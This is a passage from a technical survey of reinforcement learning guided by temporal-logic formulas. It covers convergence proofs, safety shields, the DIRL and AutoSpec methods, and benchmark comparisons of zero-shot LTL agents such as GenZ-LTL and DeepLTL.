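2. An environment with finitely many states has finitely many policies that take one fixed action in each state. There is therefore a smallest gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Once the tolerance is smaller than this gap, every nearly optimal policy is optimal.
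3. As in the proof by Le and colleagues, the failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. After the last failure, the algorithm produces only optimal policies.

Suppose p is one in a million in environments A and B. The guess then first falls below p at stage 20. The gap between the two fixed choices is 1, so the tolerance is already small enough at that stage. The chance that stage 20 or any later stage fails is at most 1/2¹⁹, or about one in 500,000.

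This doesn't contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues, because the algorithm can't tell when it has reached stage 20. At stage 10, it assumes that no transition is rarer than 1 in 1,024. If the agent stays at the start many thousands of times, the algorithm treats both actions as leading nowhere, just as it would in an environment where that was true. The theorem rules out a single number of samples that is enough for every p, while the new result guarantees only that some number is enough for each p.

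Le and colleagues had already proved convergence for LTL, but the new proof links the decisive stage to properties of the environment. Palasamudram and colleagues also calculate a very conservative lower bound on the gap between policies. For the four-state example with ε = 0.005, the bound is about 10⁻⁴⁴, so the proof would guarantee optimal policies only from stage 147. The true gap is 0.5, and the guess for p_min is small enough from stage 8.

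The algorithm is for "eventually reach" tasks, but other LTL tasks reduce to these. After combining the environment with an automaton, one can find the states from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. This requires knowing only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. The remaining problem is to maximize the probability of reaching one of those states.

### From the proof to a working program

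The proof requires far more simulated runs than any computer could perform. That number is based on a cautious estimate of how often a run will include the rarest transition. For 10 states, two actions and an agent that acts at random 10% of the time, the estimate at stage 5 is about one run in 10²⁸.

The proof doesn't cover the program that Palasamudram and colleagues tested, because that program uses much smaller batches and relies on rules of thumb to decide when a run is stuck and when to stop training. Its batches grow with the square of k and with the number of states discovered so far.

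They ran it on nine standard benchmarks, ten times each. The table shows five of them.

| Benchmark | States | Best possible satisfaction probability | Learned policy | Stage at which the policy settled | Samples by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
| Dining philosophers | 956 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |
| Pacman | 498 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
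| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569,282,328 |

The learned policies came within 0.01 of the best possible result on all nine benchmarks. In Zeroconf, one of the four not shown, the best possible probability is 0.00, so matching it is little evidence of learning. In the median benchmark, the policies settled at stage 2, when the algorithm still assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.25 and allows an error of 0.25. These results are good evidence that the program works on these benchmarks, but the proof doesn't explain why it succeeds so early.

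The bounds took much longer to converge than the policies. In the dining philosophers benchmark, the policy was optimal from stage 2, but the bounds only began to close at around stage 16. For about 14 stages, someone who didn't know the right answer would have had little evidence that the policy was good.

### Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

All of these guarantees concern the policy the agent ends up with, so they allow a robot to crash thousands of times while it learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposes a different use of temporal logic, in which a safety formula is used to build a program called a shield. The shield stops the agent from taking unsafe actions during and after training. The agent still learns the rest of its task from rewards.

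A shield needs a model of everything in the environment that affects safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a shield works with a delivery drone that flies over a grid of buildings in a south-west wind. If the drone flies north, either it moves one cell north or the wind pushes it north-east. The shield ignores how likely each outcome is and treats the wind as an opponent that always chooses the worst one.

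The calculation works backwards from the collisions. It marks a cell as dangerous if every action there could lead to a collision. It then marks each cell where every action could lead to an already marked cell, and repeats this until no cells are left to mark. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are unmarked cells. It allows at least one action from any unmarked cell, so a drone that starts in one can always avoid a collision.

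The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. In the second case, the algorithm should credit the reward to the replacement, because otherwise the agent will misjudge the action it chose. In one demonstration, a drone had to deliver a package while avoiding a second drone. The shield was designed on the assumption that the second drone was trying to hit the first. The shielded agent never collided and learned in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, after many collisions.

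When no action is completely safe, the shield can allow a small risk. It permits an action if the agent could still keep the probability of an accident within the next h steps below a chosen limit. Könighofer and colleagues limit the number of steps because even a very unlikely accident will almost certainly happen eventually, like the one-in-a-million slip.

This rule limits the risk that remains after each action, not the risk over the whole run. In one of the paper's examples, a risky action causes an accident with probability 0.1, a safe action never does, and the limit is 0.1 over four steps. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could always choose the safe action afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action four times has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

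A second demonstration compared limits of 0%, 3% and 5% over 20 steps, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind would displace the drone. Lower limits led to fewer collisions. At 3% and 5%, the agent learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield. At 0%, it took a long detour around a building and earned less.

Shielding avoids the impossibility theorem because the designer supplies the information that the agent can't reliably learn. In environment A, a correct model shows that a₂ can lead to the trap, so the shield blocks a₂ from the first step. This leaves only a₁, which reaches the goal with probability 1. If the model leaves out the one-in-a-million step into the trap, the shield allows a₂. A shield also can't correct a camera that mistakes a building for open sky.

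A shield can't usually enforce an "eventually" formula directly, because no single action breaks it. It can only keep the agent out of states where success has become impossible, for example by stopping a drone from draining its battery before it arrives. The agent still has to find the goal. Könighofer and colleagues note that it will if, among other conditions, it keeps trying occasional random actions, but this gives no limit on how long the search will take.

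## A warehouse robot that learns one subtask at a time

A shield keeps an agent out of danger but doesn't help it finish a task. When a task has several stages, the formula can help because it lists them. Jothimurugan and colleagues illustrate this with a warehouse robot that starts in region A. It must visit region X or E and then go to region C, avoiding obstacles throughout. The robot can drive directly to C from X, but not from E.

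### Equal rewards for X and E

The formula treats X and E as equally good, so a reward calculated from the formula alone does too. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, built a tool that produces such rewards automatically. It translates the formula into an automaton that tracks completed subtasks and stores numbers, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle so far. If a run ends before the task is complete, its reward depends on how many subtasks the robot completed and how close it came to completing the next one.

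Suppose X and E are both 10 metres from C in a straight line. In a simplified version of this reward, the robot earns 20 points for the first subtask, minus its smallest distance to C since completing it. The robot therefore has 20 − 10 = 10 points when it arrives at either X or E. From X, it can drive straight to C, and its reward rises until it gets there. From E, it can drive towards C until a wall stops it 4 metres from C, which raises its reward to 16.

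The robot could still complete the task by driving back and taking the route through X. Because its reward depends on the smallest distance so far, the reward would stay the same until the robot came within 4 metres of C from the other side. Small changes to the policy therefore bring no improvement, and training can get stuck. If E is easier to reach than X, the robot will probably find E first.

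This myopia differs from the kind in the four-state example, where discounting gave the wrong policy the highest return. Here, every run that completes the task earns more than every run that doesn't. In an environment without randomness, the best policy for the reward is therefore also best for the formula, but the learner doesn't find it.

The tool worked well when a choice could not lead to a dead end. It was tested on seven tasks for a simulated robot moving in a plane, including one with a choice between two places that each had a clear path to the next. On five of the tasks, every training run reached a success rate close to 100%. On the two longest, which required visiting four and five places in order, four out of five runs reached that rate.

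### The SPECTRL language

The tool reads formulas in a language called SPECTRL, which has four constructs:

| Construct | Meaning |
|---|---|
| eventually p | The robot reaches a state in region p |
| φ ensuring p | The robot completes φ and stays in region p while doing so |
| φ; ψ | The robot completes φ, then ψ |
| φ or ψ | The robot completes at least one of the two |

With O for the obstacles, the warehouse task is

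((eventually X or eventually E); eventually C) ensuring ¬O.

The outer brackets matter. If "ensuring ¬O" applied only to "eventually C", the robot could hit obstacles on its way to X or E.

SPECTRL can express less than LTL. A run satisfies a SPECTRL formula as soon as some finite part of it does, so the robot can hit a shelf after it reaches C and still satisfy the formula, as with ¬o U g. The language can't express an endless patrol. It also has no "and" between tasks, so a designer who wants a robot to collect three items in any order has to write out all six orders as alternatives.

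### From the formula to a graph

These restrictions make it easy to split a task into parts. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, translate each formula into a graph whose vertices are regions and whose edges are subtasks. The graph for the warehouse task takes four steps:

1. "Eventually X" gives an edge from the start to X, and "eventually E" gives an edge from the start to E.
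2. "Or" merges the two starts into one vertex, A, with edges to X and E.
3. The semicolon connects each possible end of the first stage to the next stage, which adds the edges X→C and E→C.
4. "Ensuring ¬O" attaches the condition "avoid the obstacles" to all four edges.

A run satisfies the formula exactly when it follows some path through the graph from A to C and meets the condition on each edge. The graph has at most one more vertex than the formula has operators, whereas an automaton for an LTL formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's size. But the graph represents only the formula, so the robot has to discover that a wall in the warehouse separates E from C.

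### Planning and learning in turn

The 2021 paper's algorithm, DIRL, discovers such facts by combining reinforcement learning with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a graph. It repeats these steps:

1. Choose the unprocessed vertex with the lowest known path cost from the start. At first this is A, with a cost of 0.
2. For each edge leaving that vertex, train a separate policy to reach the next region safely.
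3. Run each new policy many times and estimate its success probability, P.
4. Give the edge a cost of −log P, and update the cheapest known path to the next region.

DIRL stops when the unprocessed vertex with the lowest path weight is a goal. It then chains the policies along the lowest-weight path to that goal. The robot follows one policy until it enters the next region, then switches to the next policy.

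The logarithm is needed because Dijkstra's algorithm adds edge weights, while the probability of completing a path is the product of the success probabilities along it. Adding −log 0.9 and −log 0.8 gives −log(0.9 × 0.8), so the path with the lowest total weight has the highest probability of success.

Suppose the robot learns to reach E with probability 0.95 and X with probability 0.9. From X it can then learn to reach C with probability 0.8, but from E only with probability 0.1. With natural logarithms, DIRL proceeds as follows:

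| Vertex processed | Success probabilities of the new policies | Lowest known costs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | A→X: 0.9, A→E: 0.95 | E: 0.051, X: 0.105 |
| E | E→C: 0.1 | X: 0.105, C: 2.354 |
| X | X→C: 0.8 | C: 0.329 |
| C | none, because C is the goal | – |

DIRL tries E first, as the myopic learner does. It then finds that C is hard to reach from E, so it processes X before accepting that path. The route through X succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, compared with 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 through E.

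This order can also reduce the amount of training. If the robot's probability of reaching E were only 0.6, the cost of E would be 0.511. DIRL would process X first, find a path to C with a cost of 0.329, and stop without training a policy for E→C. Even a perfect policy for that edge could not raise the success probability of the route through E above 0.6.

Each edge still needs a reward to train its policy. The reward can be 1 for success and 0 for failure, or it can be shaped, based on the distance to the next region with a penalty for entering an obstacle. A shaped reward can teach the robot to stop at a wall near its target, as in the region B example. DIRL evaluates an edge by its success rate, not its reward, so an edge with such a policy gets a very high weight in the shortest-path search, and the planner looks for another route.

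### Tests with rooms and a robot arm

The 2021 experiments compared DIRL with the 2020 tool's shaped rewards, the robustness reward from Li and colleagues, several reward-machine methods from Toro Icarte and colleagues, and R-AVI, which also plans over regions.

The first environment had nine rooms, and the robot started in the bottom-left one. Most methods did reasonably well when the robot only had to reach the top-left or bottom-right corner. In the next task, it then had to continue to the top-right corner, and walls blocked the direct way there from the bottom right. Only DIRL and R-AVI learned it. A harder version added an obstacle on the way to the top-left corner, which made the better choice harder to reach, and only DIRL succeeded. These results are consistent with the other methods choosing the wrong corner, but the extra stage also made the task longer and required memory, which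 the robustness method lacked.

A second environment had 16 rooms. Its tasks had up to four segments, and in each one the robot had to reach a diagonally opposite room through one of two other rooms. Jothimurugan and colleagues report that the graphs for the five tasks had 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 edges. No other method could handle more than one segment (four edges). DIRL learned good policies for all five tasks, even in a variant with many blocked doors. The number of training steps it needed to reach a given success rate, such as 80%, grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. Training on the largest task ran for about 20 million steps.

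To complete four segments, a robot has to succeed at eight subtasks in a row. To do that 80% of the time, it has to succeed at each subtask about 97% of the time. Splitting up a task therefore helps most when the robot can learn each part almost perfectly.

The third environment was a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a block and move it to a goal. Its state consists of 25 numbers. The formula had four stages:

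eventually near the block; eventually holding it; eventually lifting it; eventually at the goal.

In another version, the arm also had to choose between two pairs of goals and visit both goals in the chosen pair. DIRL learned all the arm tasks, and the other methods were ineffective. According to the 2025 tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues, DIRL needed fewer than 400,000 steps.

DIRL also avoids the problem that left Popov and colleagues' arm holding its brick, because once an arm trained with DIRL holds the block, it switches to a new policy whose reward depends only on the next stage.

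DIRL could restart the simulator in any state it had already visited, an advantage that doesn't come from the formula. This let it practise a late subtask without repeating the earlier ones, while most of the other methods had to attempt the whole task each time. Starting close to success also helped the brick-stacking arm, so some of DIRL's advantage may come from the restarts rather than from planning.

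A physical robot can't be reset to a point midway through a task, so the 2021 paper suggests using the policies learned so far to bring it to that point. To practise the eighth subtask in the 16-room environment, the robot would have to complete seven others first. If it succeeded at each of them 97% of the time, it would fail to reach the eighth in about one attempt in five.

### Waypoints and arrival points

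DIRL can plan only with the regions the user names. If the user writes only "eventually C ensuring ¬O", the graph has a single edge, and DIRL becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward.

The formula for the robot arm shows how much guidance a user may have to supply. If the goal is only to move the block, "eventually at the goal" states the whole task. The other three stages are there to help the arm learn, but they also change what counts as success. "Near the block" requires the gripper to be wide open and slightly above the block, so an arm that pushed the block to its goal would not satisfy the formula. The formula therefore mixes the task with the guidance, as reward engineering does.

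A second limitation is that a policy's success depends on where the previous policy leaves the robot. A policy trained to drive from the centre of X to C may fail if the robot enters X at a corner. DIRL therefore trains each policy from the states in which the robot actually arrives, so it can't train all the edges at once. It has to train a policy to reach X before it can train one that starts there.

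Training in this order makes the success probabilities consistent. The 2021 paper proves that the chained policy satisfies the formula with probability at least equal to the product of its edges' true success probabilities. The probability can be higher because a run that leaves the planned path may complete the task another way.

However, DIRL may not find the best chain, because it trains each policy without considering the next subtask. Suppose the robot can learn either of two ways to reach X:

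| Way of reaching X | Reaches X | Then reaches C | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, ending in a corner | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| Slow, ending near the door to C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The edge A→X rewards the robot only for reaching X, so DIRL learns the fast way. This is the same myopia as before, but here it affects where in X the robot ends up. Planning over the graph can't correct it, because the graph represents all of X as one vertex.

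The chained policy also follows the same sequence of regions in every run. If a wall divided X in two, a robot that entered on the left might need a different route from one that entered on the right. The DIRL paper acknowledges this limitation and suggests that a modified algorithm could remove it.

### Refining a formula automatically

A user could fix the corner problem by shrinking X to the area near the door, but only after working out why the robot fails. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, automate this repair. Their program, AutoSpec, first runs an algorithm such as DIRL. When an edge's success rate is below a chosen threshold, AutoSpec collects runs of its policy and tries four changes in order:

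1. It shrinks the target region to the part that successful runs reached, and adds the places where runs failed to the forbidden area.
2. It adds a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs, which splits the edge into two shorter ones.
3. It separates the starting states that led to success from those that led to failure, and makes the good ones a new region for the previous subtask to reach.
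4. It adds a detour through another region in the graph from which the robot can reach the same target.

In the example with two ways of reaching X, the third change would create a smaller region near the door, and the robot would learn to arrive there. In the original warehouse, the fourth change could add an edge from E to X, so that a robot at E could still get to C.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined formula also satisfies the original one. AutoSpec can therefore make a task stricter, but it can't count a run that fails the original task as a success. This restores some of the separation between task and guidance, since the user's formula still defines success while the refined one guides training.

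But the refined formula may rule out good solutions. AutoSpec marks a forbidden area by drawing the smallest convex shape around the states just before failures. If the robot crashes on both sides of a doorway, that shape can cover the doorway too. The algorithm therefore retrains the policy after a change and keeps the change only if the new success rate exceeds the threshold.

The researchers tested each change in a room environment with a matching fault:

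| Fault | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal region is a trap | Shrink the target region | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest route uses a dangerous passage | Enlarge the forbidden area | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long for one policy | Add a waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| The goal is unreachable from some starting states | Restrict the starting region | 40% | 80% |

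A fifth test completely blocked the direct route to the goal, and the robot reached it by the detour instead. These tests show that each change can repair the fault it was designed for, but not how often such faults occur in formulas that people write. None of the improved rates in the table reached the 99% threshold used in all the experiments, so the researchers must have applied the rule for keeping changes less strictly than the published algorithm does.

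A less tailored test used environments of 100 rooms with randomly placed walls and regions. Over five training runs, DIRL alone succeeded about 20% of the time and DIRL with AutoSpec about 60%. Average training time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds because AutoSpec added four to seven edges to the original eight. AutoSpec also improved DIRL's results with a simulated robot arm that had to move around an invisible wall.

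AutoSpec did not help every learning algorithm. Ambadkar and colleagues also combined it with LSTS, an algorithm from *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). LSTS uses the same kind of graph but divides training among many edges at once. In a 100-room environment where AutoSpec had raised DIRL's success rate from almost zero to about 60%, LSTS never completed the later subtasks. AutoSpec needs successful runs to shrink a target, place a waypoint or pick out good starting states, so it could not do any of these for those subtasks. A user whose robot never completes a subtask by chance must still add a waypoint by hand.

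## A benchmark of agents given formulas they were not trained on

DIRL trains its policies for one formula. The warehouse owner can change the formula in a minute to add a stop or a new place to avoid, but the robot then needs more training. Several research groups have therefore trained a single agent on many small tasks and then given it new formulas without further training. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compares five such methods in shared environments. Earlier papers had usually tested a method in one environment or a few similar ones.

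### The environments and formulas

SpecRLBench has 19 environment variants, which belong to three families:

- Letter is a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters, each in two random cells. The agent moves one cell at a time, and a run lasts at most 75 steps.
- Zone is a walled area with coloured regions, where a run lasts at most 1,000 steps. The robot can be a simple point, a car with two driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel, or a four-legged "ant". It has either a camera or lidar, which measures the distance to each colour in many directions.
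- Arm is a seven-jointed robot arm surrounded by coloured regions. The formula can restrict only the gripper, or the gripper and the rest of the arm separately.

Some variants limit how far the agent can see, let the regions move, or put several robots in the same space. Letters and regions change position from run to run, so the agent can't memorise a route.

The atomic propositions are statements such as "at letter a" or "in the green region". Some formulas describe tasks that end, such as reaching several regions in order while avoiding others. Guo and colleagues call all of these tasks finite-horizon, although many have no fixed deadline. Other formulas describe endless tasks, in which the robot must avoid forbidden regions and also keep returning to certain regions, eventually stay in one forever, or follow each visit to one region with a later visit to another.

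For tasks that end, the benchmark measures how often the agent succeeds, breaks a safety rule or runs out of time. For endless tasks, it measures violations and counts visits to the automaton's accepting states. Each result is an average over five trained agents, with 100 runs per agent.

### Giving the formula to a neural network

The simplest approach is to give the policy the formula itself as input. In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) used formula progression to keep only the unfinished part of the formula. A neural network converts the structure of that part into a list of numbers, which the policy receives along with its observations. The network has to learn from experience what operators such as "until" mean. Vaezipoor and colleagues pretrained it before the main training and tested it on sets of up to about 10³⁹ possible tasks.

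*Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the network an automaton instead. The network is first trained on random automata in a toy environment with one state, so it learns to interpret them before it has to control a robot. Each automaton starts as a chain of subtasks, with something to reach and something to avoid, and is then changed at random.

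Neither method can handle endless tasks. Progression never reduces an endless task to "true", so an agent trained with LTL2Action never receives its reward. The automata in the other method accept a run only when it finishes.

GCRL-LTL splits up the task, much as DIRL does. It trains a policy to reach any single proposition, then searches the new formula's automaton for a good path. According to *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024), GCRL-LTL considers safety only while the robot is moving, not when it chooses the path.

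### DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL on the same formula

DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL also split the formula into subgoals, but DeepLTL shows the policy the whole sequence and GenZ-LTL shows it only the current subgoal. One of the benchmark's formulas for Zone illustrates the difference:

¬green U ((blue ∨ magenta) ∧ (¬green U yellow)).

The robot must reach a blue or magenta region, then a yellow one, without touching green on the way. DeepLTL handles this as follows:

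1. A program translates the formula into an automaton and finds every path from its current state to an accepting loop. Here there is one path: blue or magenta, then yellow.
2. It writes the path as a sequence of things to reach and avoid: "reach blue or magenta, avoid green; reach yellow, avoid green".
3. A neural network reads the sequence from the end to the beginning and summarises it for the policy. The policy chooses each movement from this summary and the robot's observations.
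4. When the robot reaches blue or magenta, the automaton changes state and the sequence shrinks to "reach yellow, avoid green".

If the formula had allowed several paths, the agent would have used a learned estimate of future reward to choose between them. The policy accounts for yellow coming next, so it can go to blue or magenta, whichever makes the whole trip shorter.

DeepLTL trains the agent on randomly generated sequences, so it doesn't need any formulas during training. It starts with single targets and moves on to longer sequences. The agent earns 1 for completing a sequence, −1 for touching something it should avoid, and 0 otherwise.

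Jackermeier and Abate deliberately discount every step because they want quick solutions, even if these are slightly less reliable. This brings back the problem from the four-state example. SpecRLBench uses γ = 0.94 for Letter, so a certain success after 20 steps is worth 0.94²⁰, or about 0.29, while a 50% chance of success after five steps is worth about 0.37 if failing only means getting stuck. Jackermeier and Abate note that eventual discounting would also work with their method.

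GenZ-LTL comes from Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*. It starts from the same kind of automaton but proceeds differently:

1. It lists the possible next subgoals separately: "reach blue, avoid green" and "reach magenta, avoid green".
2. For each one, it simplifies the lidar readings. It keeps the distances to the target colour and merges the distances to all forbidden colours, using the shortest in each direction. The policy then sees only "target" and "avoid", so it can use the same skill for every colour.
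3. It compares the subgoals using two learned estimates, one of the reward for reaching the target and one of the worst safety violation on the way. It chooses the subgoal with the best balance.
4. When the robot reaches blue or magenta, the next subgoal is "reach yellow, avoid green".

If a subgoal takes much longer than subgoals took at the end of training, GenZ-LTL switches to an alternative. Guo and colleagues tested this with a formula that allowed the robot to reach either magenta or a place that was both blue and green, in an area where blue and green never overlapped. The other methods often got stuck trying to reach the impossible place, while GenZ-LTL switched to magenta.

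GenZ-LTL also treats avoidance as a hard constraint. Suppose a short route through Zone takes 50 steps and ends in the forbidden green region 3% of the time, while a safe detour takes 100 steps. With DeepLTL's rewards of 1 for success and −1 for a violation, and the benchmark's γ of 0.998, the short route scores (0.97 − 0.03) × 0.998⁵⁰, or about 0.85, and the detour about 0.82, so DeepLTL would favour the short route. GenZ-LTL instead maximises reward among policies that never enter a forbidden region, whenever such a policy exists. Its training only approximates this rule, so the trained robot still makes occasional mistakes.

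### Familiar and unfamiliar formulas

In each of the three families, Guo and colleagues tested each method on five formulas similar to its training tasks and five dissimilar ones. The table shows the average success rates.

| Environment and formulas | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | Automaton embeddings | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, familiar | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
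| Letter, unfamiliar | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Zone, familiar | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Zone, unfamiliar | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Arm, familiar | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Arm, unfamiliar | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Every method did worse on the unfamiliar formulas, except GenZ-LTL on the arm. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to automata or subgoal sequences that differ from those in training. But the unfamiliar formulas are also longer, with five subgoals each compared with an average of 2.6 for the familiar ones, and more subgoals mean more chances to fail.

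A rough calculation can separate the two effects. If all subgoals are equally hard, a success rate of 0.83 on 2.6 subgoals becomes 0.83^(5/2.6), or 0.70, on five. This matches DeepLTL's result in Letter, and the same calculation predicts its result in Zone to within 0.01. Length alone could therefore explain DeepLTL's decline. It can't explain LTL2Action's decline in Letter, where the calculation predicts 0.36 and the agent scored 0.01. For the automaton embeddings in Zone, the calculation predicts 0.85, but the actual result was 0.69.

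On unfamiliar formulas in Letter, DeepLTL ran out of time in 27% of runs and broke a rule in only 3%. Its successful runs took an average of 14 steps out of the 75 allowed, so the agent was probably getting stuck in the runs that timed out rather than moving slowly.

GenZ-LTL and the benchmark have the same four authors, and the benchmark's observations separate the information about each region in the way GenZ-LTL needs. Both are reasons to look for results from other groups. Jackermeier and Abate originally reported success rates of 0.97 to 1.00 for DeepLTL on their letter-grid formulas. When Guo and colleagues reran DeepLTL on four of those formulas in 2025, they got 0.81 to 0.91.

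### Endless tasks and longer sequences

The methods differ most in safety on endless tasks. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent entered a forbidden place.

| Task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, respond to each visit | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Letter, keep returning | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Zone, respond to each visit | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Zone, keep returning | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
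| Zone, settle in one region | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Arm, keep returning | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Small risks add up over a long run. In Letter, DeepLTL broke a rule in 37% of the runs where it had to keep returning to five letters. Its safe runs averaged about 13 rounds, which suggests a risk of roughly 3.5% per round. GenZ-LTL averaged almost 50 rounds with a risk of less than 0.1% per round. But any constant risk per round, even one in a million, reduces the probability of satisfying an endless formula to 0. The benchmark's runs are long but finite, so they can rank the methods but can't show that any of them satisfies such a formula.

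An agent can also have a low violation rate and still fail the task. When the arm had to settle in one region, GenZ-LTL never broke a rule, but it averaged only one visit to an accepting state, compared with about 8,000 in the corresponding Zone task.

Guo and colleagues also lengthened the sequences in Letter from 2 to 10 subgoals. The success rates of LTL2Action, DeepLTL and the automaton embeddings fell steadily. Offering several alternative targets at each stage shortened the routes but made LTL2Action and DeepLTL fail more often, because the formulas were less like those in training. When the agents had to avoid more letters, even GenZ-LTL succeeded less often, although it still had the fewest violations. All the methods took more steps than the shortest possible route required.

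Success also fell as the robot became harder to control, from the point robot to the car to the ant. Replacing lidar with a camera, limiting the agent's view or letting the regions move reduced success and increased violations.

### Two robots with one formula

A single formula can also describe a task for two robots. Guo and colleagues gave each robot a policy trained for a robot working alone. A central program followed the shortest path through the automaton and assigned each robot its next subgoal. Guo and colleagues ignored collisions between the robots.

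GenZ-LTL succeeded 80% of the time when the robots had separate tasks and 69% when both had to be in the same region at once. The rates were 63% and 51% for DeepLTL, and 60% and 44% for GCRL-LTL. If two robots each succeed 98% of the time, as GenZ-LTL did on familiar formulas in Zone, both succeed about 96% of the time. The joint task must therefore have caused much of the drop from 96%, even when the robots didn't need to cooperate.

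On endless tasks, GenZ-LTL broke a safety rule in 6% to 8% of runs, DeepLTL in 17% to 48% and GCRL-LTL in 25% to 27%. All three methods fail on some formulas because the robots can't communicate. For example, a formula may require one robot to stay out of a region until the other has finished part of its task.

### When an early choice spoils a later subgoal

GenZ-LTL's high scores do not establish that looking ahead is unnecessary. In Zone, choosing blue over magenta usually only means a detour, because the robot can still reach yellow from either. The warehouse robot that drove to E had a wall in its way, and GenZ-LTL could make the same mistake.

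*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of Zone where early choices matter more. When the robot first enters a purple region, all the green regions disappear for the rest of the run. The table compares GenZ-LTL and DeepLTL with the paper's new method, StructLTL.

| Formulas in the modified Zone | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
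|---|---|---|---|
| Three formulas that require looking ahead | 0.49–0.65 | 0.78–0.89 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Five other formulas | 0.92–1.00 | 0.85–0.96 | 0.93–0.99 |

A rival group confirmed that GenZ-LTL does very well when subgoals don't interfere with each other but often fails when they do. The two methods whose agents see later subgoals kept most of their success when subgoals interfered.

StructLTL uses sequences like DeepLTL's but describes each subgoal with a short logical formula. Suppose a robot can make progress when the true propositions are a alone, a and b, a and d, or a, b and d. DeepLTL lists all four combinations, while StructLTL writes "a and not c". This helps when many propositions can be true together, as in a simulated warehouse where the agent carries crates and vases. On one task, picking up a crate and not putting it down before reaching region B, StructLTL succeeded in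 95% of runs and DeepLTL in 67%. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 6%, but it was run without its simplified observations, which don't work in that environment.

Training also takes fairly little compute. Jackermeier and colleagues trained ten agents in parallel on one desktop graphics card in about 30 minutes for the modified Zone and three hours for the warehouse. Each agent could then attempt any formula built from the same propositions.

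### What the benchmark leaves out

SpecRLBench gives the agent the set of true propositions after every step, so even a robot with a camera can update its automaton without recognising that it has reached green. StructLTL also depends on correct labels. The results therefore measure how well an agent follows a formula when its labelling function makes no mistakes.

Most of the propositions are also about being in a region. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that coloured regions are an abstract substitute for real goals. They left out grasping and placing to test temporal logic rather than manipulation, and they argue that these skills build on reaching. But Popov and colleagues' arm could reach its brick and still flip it instead of picking it up. In StructLTL's warehouse, picking up a crate is a single command, so the agent doesn't have to learn to grasp either.

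New formulas can rearrange propositions the agent already knows, but can't easily include unfamiliar ones. For example, an agent that has learned about blue, green, magenta and yellow regions may not know what to do with "near a person". Guo and colleagues list handling new propositions as an open problem.

### Predicting success instead of tracking an automaton

All the methods in the benchmark that handle endless tasks build an automaton, which can become very large. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) replaces the automaton with a neural network called the predictor. The predictor reads the run's history so far and estimates the probability that the agent will satisfy the formula. The policy, or actor, receives the current state and the predictor's internal features, the numbers used to calculate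 that estimate.

In the hall, the office robot might usually succeed if it has coffee but often fail if it doesn't. A predictor that gets both probabilities of success right must have kept track of whether the robot has coffee. The actor can then use the predictor's features in place of the automaton state. After each batch of runs, a program checks which ones satisfied the formula, and both networks learn from the results.

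Brozovich and colleagues prove that an actor with this information can do as well as one that remembers the entire run, under two assumptions:

- Some deterministic automaton describes the task, and a run succeeds when it reaches an accepting state. The agent doesn't need to know this automaton.
- In any given environment state, different automaton states lead to clearly different probabilities of success. If the predictor's error is at most ε, these probabilities must differ by more than 4ε.

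The second assumption is strong. A robot halfway between A and B that must visit both may have the same chance of success whether it has visited only A or only B, but it needs to go in opposite directions in the two cases. Early in training, the agent almost never succeeds, so all the probabilities are close to zero. The method can still work in such cases because the actor receives all the predictor's features, not just the final probability. In the experiments, a simple classifier could identify the automaton state from these features with 94% to more than 99% accuracy.

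On an endless task for a simulated four-legged robot, Actor-Predictor earned an average reward of 0.091, compared with 0.072 for CyclER, which had access to the automaton. Actor-Predictor learned more slowly at first because it received no rewards for partial progress.

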